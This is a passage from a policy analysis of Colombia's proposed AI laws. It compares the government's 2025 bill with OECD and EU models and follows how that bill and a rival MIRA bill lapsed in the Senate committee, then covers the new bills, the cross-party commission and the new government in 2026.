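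| Public support for AI | Five OECD recommendations to governments | Research, infrastructure, sandboxes, training and cooperation | Copied in outline |
| Retraining | OECD recommendation to governments | A duty on employers | Added |

The July definition of an AI system was already out of date. It mentions only predictions, recommendations and decisions, but the OECD had revised its own definition to include systems that generate content. The rapporteurs mentioned content in their new definition of AI in general, which also no longer described AI as a scientific discipline. They did not update the definition of an AI system, which determines what the law covers.

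The OECD had limited influence on the sixteen principles. Three of the headings in the May version (human intervention and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and equity; social and environmental well-being) match those in Chile's bill, according to the memorandum's summary of it. The July text has no separate principle for robustness or accountability, two of the OECD's five principles, though both appear in the definitions and in the duties of developers.

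The OECD had more influence on the chapters of the bill that drew less attention. Chapters V to VIII, which range from research to international cooperation, largely follow the OECD's recommendations to governments.

### A poor copy?

Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, argued that Colombia can borrow Europe's principles but not the institutions that enforce them. The result would be "regulatory mimicry", in which local companies would face duties they could not meet while the law did little to restrain the foreign companies that build the most powerful systems. He wrote in August 2026 about the next version, Bill 025/2026C, but the provisions he criticised on risk levels and MinCiencias's powers were already in the July 2025 text.

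The rapporteurs had already answered a similar charge in their report, printed in the Gaceta del Congreso. They wrote that the bill follows the best international practice without copying foreign models that do not fit Colombia's economy, regions or institutions. On the same page, they also said that its risk-based approach "adopts the standards" of the EU act.

Both statements are partly true, but of different chapters. The EU act has no counterpart to the bill's chapters on education and retraining, or to principles such as local knowledge. But the bill's Article 5, on which nearly every duty for companies depends, closely adapts the European scheme. Judging whether the bill suits Colombia requires looking at that article and the ones that enforce it.

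The bill's articles mostly support Arias Rivera on capacity. MinCiencias would have to classify uses, write technical rules, coordinate the sandboxes and advise every other regulator. In its May memorandum, the government said the law required no direct additional spending because the bodies involved would reallocate their existing budgets. In December the rapporteurs made several promises of public support optional, citing the finance ministry's opinion. In the same report they made sandbox testing compulsory for high-risk systems, which would have added to the state's work without additional funding.

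He is also right about the local firm that uses a foreign model, as the Cali example shows. Article 5 of the bill partly addresses this by making each party's duties depend on its role and on how much control it has over the risk. A sensible regulator could use that to excuse the Cali firm from analysing data it cannot see. But article 6 sets minimum contents for the assessment and makes no exception for small firms, and a firm would not know which article the regulator would follow.

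His claim about foreign companies needs more qualification. The July text expressly covers them, assigns them duties as developers and providers, and allows the authorities to block their systems. It is less certain that Colombia would use that power against a product that thousands of its own companies rely on.

Arias Rivera also objects that a ministry would decide which uses are high-risk, and so which companies have the heavier duties. His concern is more constitutional than technical, because classification can affect fundamental rights. The July text requires the ministry to give reasons, consult the public and use the areas in article 5 as its reference. But that list is open-ended, and a ministry that can add to it has much of the legislator's power. Some flexibility is useful when the technology changes faster than Congress can pass a law. A closed list of areas, within which MinCiencias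 could add or remove particular uses, would have kept most of that flexibility.

Europe differs less from Colombia than he suggests. It has more money and specialists, but after the postponement of July 2026 it had not yet shown that it could enforce its high-risk rules either. Colombia's drafters could have made enforcement easier by requiring providers to document data and accuracy, as the EU act does, and requiring deployers to assess only how they use the system. The Cali firm could make that assessment without seeing the training data.

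## How the government's bill lapsed, and the bills that followed

Congress never approved either version of the government's bill, even in committee. President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress to treat the second version as urgent. The presidents of the two committees that had to debate it, Senator Álex Flórez and Representative Haiver Rincón, were among its sponsors.

### The course of the two versions

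The ministers filed Bill 442/2025S on 7 May 2025, which left a committee forty-four days to approve it. The gazette printed the committee report only in June. Senator Soledad Tamayo later recalled that members of the Senate's Sixth Committee had discussed the bill and proposed amendments. The committee did not approve it in time, and it lapsed in June.

The second version, 043/2025S–324/2025C, had almost eleven months. The dates up to 3 December come from the committee report in the Gaceta del Congreso.

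| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | The ministers file the bill |
| 14 August | It goes to the Senate's Sixth Committee |
| 2 September | The committee's board names Senator Pedro Flórez as rapporteur |
| 8 September | The government files the urgency message |
| 18 November | The House committee's board names Representative Gerson Montaño as rapporteur |
| 3 December | The rapporteurs recommend approval |
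| 12 December | The gazette prints their report |
| 19 June 2026 | Reported date of the lapse |

An urgency message allows the Senate and House to hold the first debate jointly, but the House needed its own rapporteur for that debate. Its committee took ten weeks to name one, despite the thirty-day deadline for urgent bills.

The gazette printed a positive report on the bill in issue 2348, with a covering letter dated 4 December, and in issue 2349, with one dated 3 December. Both letters went to the same two committee presidents. *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (2026), a submission from Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, a working group run by the universities of Los Andes and Externado, mentions only the report of 3 December.

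According to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026), a joint working group of senators and representatives met at least three times and organised technical meetings with the sectors concerned. In December Senator Sonia Bernal, one of the bill's sponsors, said there was already consensus around it.

### The legal ground for the lapse

The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026, a day before the legislative year ended, according to Revista Raya. The rule that a bill must finish within two legislative years cannot have caused the lapse, although Revista Raya says it did. The ministers filed the bill in July 2025, so 2025–26 was its first legislative year and it had until June 2027. The time spent on the May version, in the previous legislative year, did not count against the refiled bill.

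Bill 043 probably lapsed under the other deadline in article 190 of Law 5, because no committee had approved it in first debate by the end of its first legislative year. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) also attributes the lapse to the change of legislative year. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2026) lists the technology bills that carried over into 2026–27 because they had passed a first debate, and Bill 043 is not among them.

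If the Sixth Committee of either chamber had approved the bill by June 2026, Congress would have had another year to complete all four debates.

### The industry's request

In *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, Juan Sebastián Lozano (2026), who also wrote the Revista Raya article, reports that the technology industry's trade association asked for the bill to be shelved on the grounds that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of those use AI.

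These figures are hard to reconcile with Senator Gustavo Moreno's statement in 2023 that about a quarter of Colombian companies used AI. Even if every large company used it, the total would be only about 10% by the association's figures. Either one of the estimates is wrong or they are based on different definitions of AI use.

If only 2.4% of small companies use AI, the bill would have cost most of them nothing at first. The association's better argument is that a yearly impact assessment could put off companies that have not started using AI yet. This worry was reasonable because the bill had no exemption for small firms that deploy high-risk systems, but Congress could have added one and kept the rest of the bill.

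In their December report, the rapporteurs answered that low- and medium-risk AI could grow without extra burdens while the state concentrated on the uses most likely to do harm. That fairly describes most of article 5, but the lighter treatment doesn't help a small firm that uses AI to screen job applicants, because that use is high-risk.

### What the university working group wanted

The working group started in October 2023. Its coordinators, Juan David Gutiérrez of Los Andes and Sandra Ortiz of Externado, brought together more than 500 people from ministries, courts, companies, unions, universities and civil society over twelve sessions. The submission they sent to both Sixth Committees on 26 March 2026 began with an online session in October 2025, after which the group took written comments until 19 March.

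Participants agreed most widely that MinCiencias should not be the national AI authority. They wanted a new, autonomous and specialised body. They also wanted:

- a closed list of banned practices, adapted to Colombia instead of copied from Europe;
- coverage of harm that a system could cause, as well as harm it has already caused;
- stronger protection for copyright holders;
- staged deadlines, depending on the level of risk;
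- compulsory retraining plans, with workers and unions taking part.

They disagreed about whether risk management should be compulsory from the start, how to define AI, and how to set fines. Some thought the bill's ceiling of 3,000 monthly minimum wages was too low to deter large technology companies and preferred a share of turnover, as in the EU, where fines can reach €35 million or 7%. It was also unclear whether the parts on personal data needed a statutory law. If they did, Congress would have had to pass the whole bill within one legislative year.

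The submission shows the range of objections better than it shows how many people held them, because most contributions are anonymous and, of the 135 people connected at the start of the October session, 35 stayed to the end. Still, people in several separate groups raised the objection to MinCiencias, and several written comments repeated it.

The December report had changed little of what the group objected to. Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor points out that the rapporteurs left the articles on scope, principles, levels of risk, the AI authority and intellectual property unchanged. On infractions, they moved further from the group's position. The group favoured guidance before punishment, but the rapporteurs deleted the July text's condition that a warning or official guidance come first.

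They also defended the choice of MinCiencias as not a "bureaucratic whim", arguing that a single ministry would give consistent technical guidance in a country whose regulators differ widely in capacity. This is a good argument for having one coordinator, but a weaker one for choosing a ministry, which answers to the president and promotes the technology it would supervise.

### The rival bill from MIRA

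The same committee had a lighter bill before it, Bill 042/2025S. Its sponsors were Senators Ana Paola Agudelo, Carlos Guevara and Manuel Virgüez of the small party MIRA, Representative Irma Luz Herrera, and Senator Esteban Quintero of Centro Democrático. Guevara and Quintero were also its rapporteurs.

According to the minutes in Gaceta del Congreso's *Actas de Comisión* (2026), Guevara told the committee that the bill aimed to promote AI through incentives, funding, centres of excellence and pilot projects, not to regulate it. He said that the national AI policy, CONPES 4144, had not been carried out because it lacked a "control tower". The bill would therefore create a National AI Council.

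Under the amendments he accepted, the council would have no staff or budget of its own and could not inspect anyone, impose penalties or issue binding rules. Other amendments added a risk-based approach and proportionality to the bill's principles. Article 14 placed obligations on those who develop, deploy or distribute AI systems. An amendment made these obligations depend on each party's role and ruled out any general duty to monitor content.

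Two of the bill's supporters disagreed about what it did. Moreno backed it because he thought Colombia needed "red lines", and he pointed to the cloned voices and faces in that year's presidential campaign. Senator Guido Echeverri backed it because it did not try to regulate AI, and he was glad that the science ministry's earlier bill, which he called reductionist, had failed. Echeverri's reading is closer to the text, since the bill's council had no power to enforce red lines.

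The committee has thirteen members and needed seven votes. On 2 June 2026 only five were present, and Álex Flórez called off the session, saying that several members were in the regions because of the presidential election. On 9 June Quintero set the agenda, under a law that lets opposition parties do so at some sessions, and moved Bill 042 up to third place.

Six members voted in the first vote on the committee report. Senator Julio Elías arrived after a short recess, and the report passed 7–0. He had left by the time the committee voted on the articles (after a phone call, according to Moreno), and only six members voted. Moreno asked for the vote to resume the next day.

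The committee evidently never completed the first debate on Bill 042. The bill is not on Externado's list of bills that carried over, and members of MIRA filed a bill with the same title in the new Congress.

Joining Bill 042 to the government's bill might have avoided the contest, and Tamayo regretted that this had not been possible. The bills could no longer be joined once the rapporteurs of Bill 042 had filed their report, which the gazette printed before the report on Bill 043.

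### What is known about the delay

The government's bill lapsed partly because the House committee was slow to name a rapporteur, which delayed the report on the bill until December, and because the election kept senators away in June. Bill 043 was not on the Senate committee's agendas for 2 and 9 June. The rules require a bill to be announced at a session before the one in which it is voted on, but Bill 043 was not among the thirty-three that the secretary announced on 9 June. A joint session with the House committee would have had its own agenda, but the senators did not speak as if they expected a joint session. Tamayo even said that the government had never refiled its bill.

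Both committee presidents had sponsored the bill, so hostility from them can't explain this. It was also possible to gather enough senators, since on 9 June ten committee members voted to declare a rice festival part of the national heritage.

The senators who wanted Bill 042 blamed its failure on the government. Echeverri said the people who had left belonged to the Historic Pact, and he suspected the science minister, Yesenia Olaya, of being behind it. Quintero suggested that the government had telephoned its allies to break the quorum. He said ministry advisers had done the same in the full Senate about a year earlier to block one of his bills. Moreno said MinTIC had asked the committee not to proceed because the ministry had its own bill.

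The voting record gives these accusations some support. Álex Flórez, Robert Daza, Sandra Jaimes and Sandra Ramírez voted on the previous bill that morning but not on Bill 042, and all four had sponsored the government's bill. But the Gaceta del Congreso does not record why they left, and none of them answered the accusations during the session. If they meant to protect Bill 043, they failed, because both bills lapsed within two weeks.

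The claim that the technology industry stopped Bill 043 is also conjecture. The industry's association asked for the bill to be stopped, and it was, but there is no public evidence that the request changed what either committee did.

### The bills of 2026

A new Congress opened on 20 July 2026. By early August its members had filed three general bills on AI and one on AI and work, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia.

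| Bill | Sponsors | Aim | Stage in early August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 025/2026C | Aída Quilcué, Alexandra Pineda, Alfredo Mondragón and others | Regulate AI for "ethical and responsible" development | In the House's Sixth Committee, without rapporteurs |
| 065/2026S | Senator John Amaya, Green Alliance | Regulate AI comprehensively, from research to supervision | Waiting to go to committee |
| 125/2026S | Senators Quintero, Juan Fernando Caicedo and others | Reconcile AI with the right to work | Waiting to go to committee |
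| 138/2026S | Agudelo, Virgüez and others | Promote AI and its responsible use | Waiting to go to committee |

Bill 025 largely reuses the government's old text, but this time members of Congress introduced it. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer at Garrigues, told Semana that it repeats most of the previous articles, with some changes to the principles on local knowledge and free competition. The new title omits the words "competitive and innovative". Sergio Michelsen of the law firm Brigard Urrutia pointed out that any new bill has to go through every debate from the start.

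Amaya's bill is based on principles such as human dignity, transparency, human oversight and the protection of personal data. It has much the same scope as Bill 025, from research and design to sale and supervision, but its text is new. Bill 138 has the same title as Bill 042 and takes a similar approach. Its principles include shared responsibility and technological neutrality.

Bill 125 revives Quintero's labour bill of 2023. Centro Democrático's *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as the correct use of AI, and Externado's summary adds job stability. Lozano complained in October that the new proposals cover risk and discrimination but not the people who lose their jobs. He counted only Bill 025 and Amaya's bill, not Bill 125, the one about employment.

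Meanwhile, a bill on AI in schools, Bill 514/2026C–245/2025S from Senators Ana María Castañeda and Alfredo Deluque, passed its fourth debate in Congress. It adds programming, data science and AI to the school subject of technology and computing. The government's bill had included similar provisions, but their passage depended on what happened to its articles on risk and penalties.

### A commission to coordinate them

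In March 2026 a database at Los Andes listed 28 pending bills that dealt significantly with AI. Because proposals were spread across so many bills, the new Congress set up a cross-party commission on the digital agenda, with members from both chambers. Senator María Lucía Villalba of Nuevo Liberalismo and Representative Daniel Briceño of Centro Democrático lead it. AI is one of its seven themes, which also include internet access, digital government and cybersecurity.

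The commission wants Congress to take a single position on AI, favoring rules that are based on evidence, proportionate to risk and suited to Colombia, without automatically adopting foreign models. Sponsors of all three general bills could probably accept that wording, but they disagree about who should enforce the rules and whether there should be fines. Congress already had a two-chamber commission on AI regulation in 2024, but it did not prevent the rivalry between Bills 042 and 043.

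The commission can seek agreement, but the Sixth Committees still have to debate the bills. The Historic Pact has six of the twenty members of the new House committee and three of the thirteen on the Senate's, so it cannot pass Bill 025 without a compromise. Pedro Flórez, Quintero, Guevara, Amaya and Villalba all sit on the Senate committee and could negotiate a single text if its president combines the Senate bills before anyone files a report.

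### The new government

President Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing opponent of Petro, took office in August 2026. *Semana* described AI regulation as part of the new government's agenda, but its article quoted lawyers and no officials. One of the lawyers, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla of Serrano Martínez, thought the government would probably not support the refiled bill as it stood, because such rules could harm the sector. His prediction does not cover a lighter bill such as MIRA's.

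In September the digital investigator Camilo Andrés García published a study of a Facebook page that had posted 1,146 videos of AI-generated people, with 384.5 million views in total. Fifty of the videos mentioned President De la Espriella, and all fifty favoured his government. According to Revista Raya, García did not identify who ran the page or link it to the campaign or the government.

The case also suggests that labelling rules have limits. Bill 043 would have required labels on deepfakes, but Facebook already labelled these videos as AI content, and García still found commenters who thought they showed real events. The university group had proposed rules aimed more closely at elections, including reports to the electoral council on how campaigns target voters and who is responsible for the content. The December report on Bill 043 did not include these rules.

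In early October, Lozano described Bill 025 and Amaya's bill as still pending and reported no vote on either. If Congress treats all four bills of 2026 as ordinary bills, they have until 20 June 2027 to pass a first committee vote.
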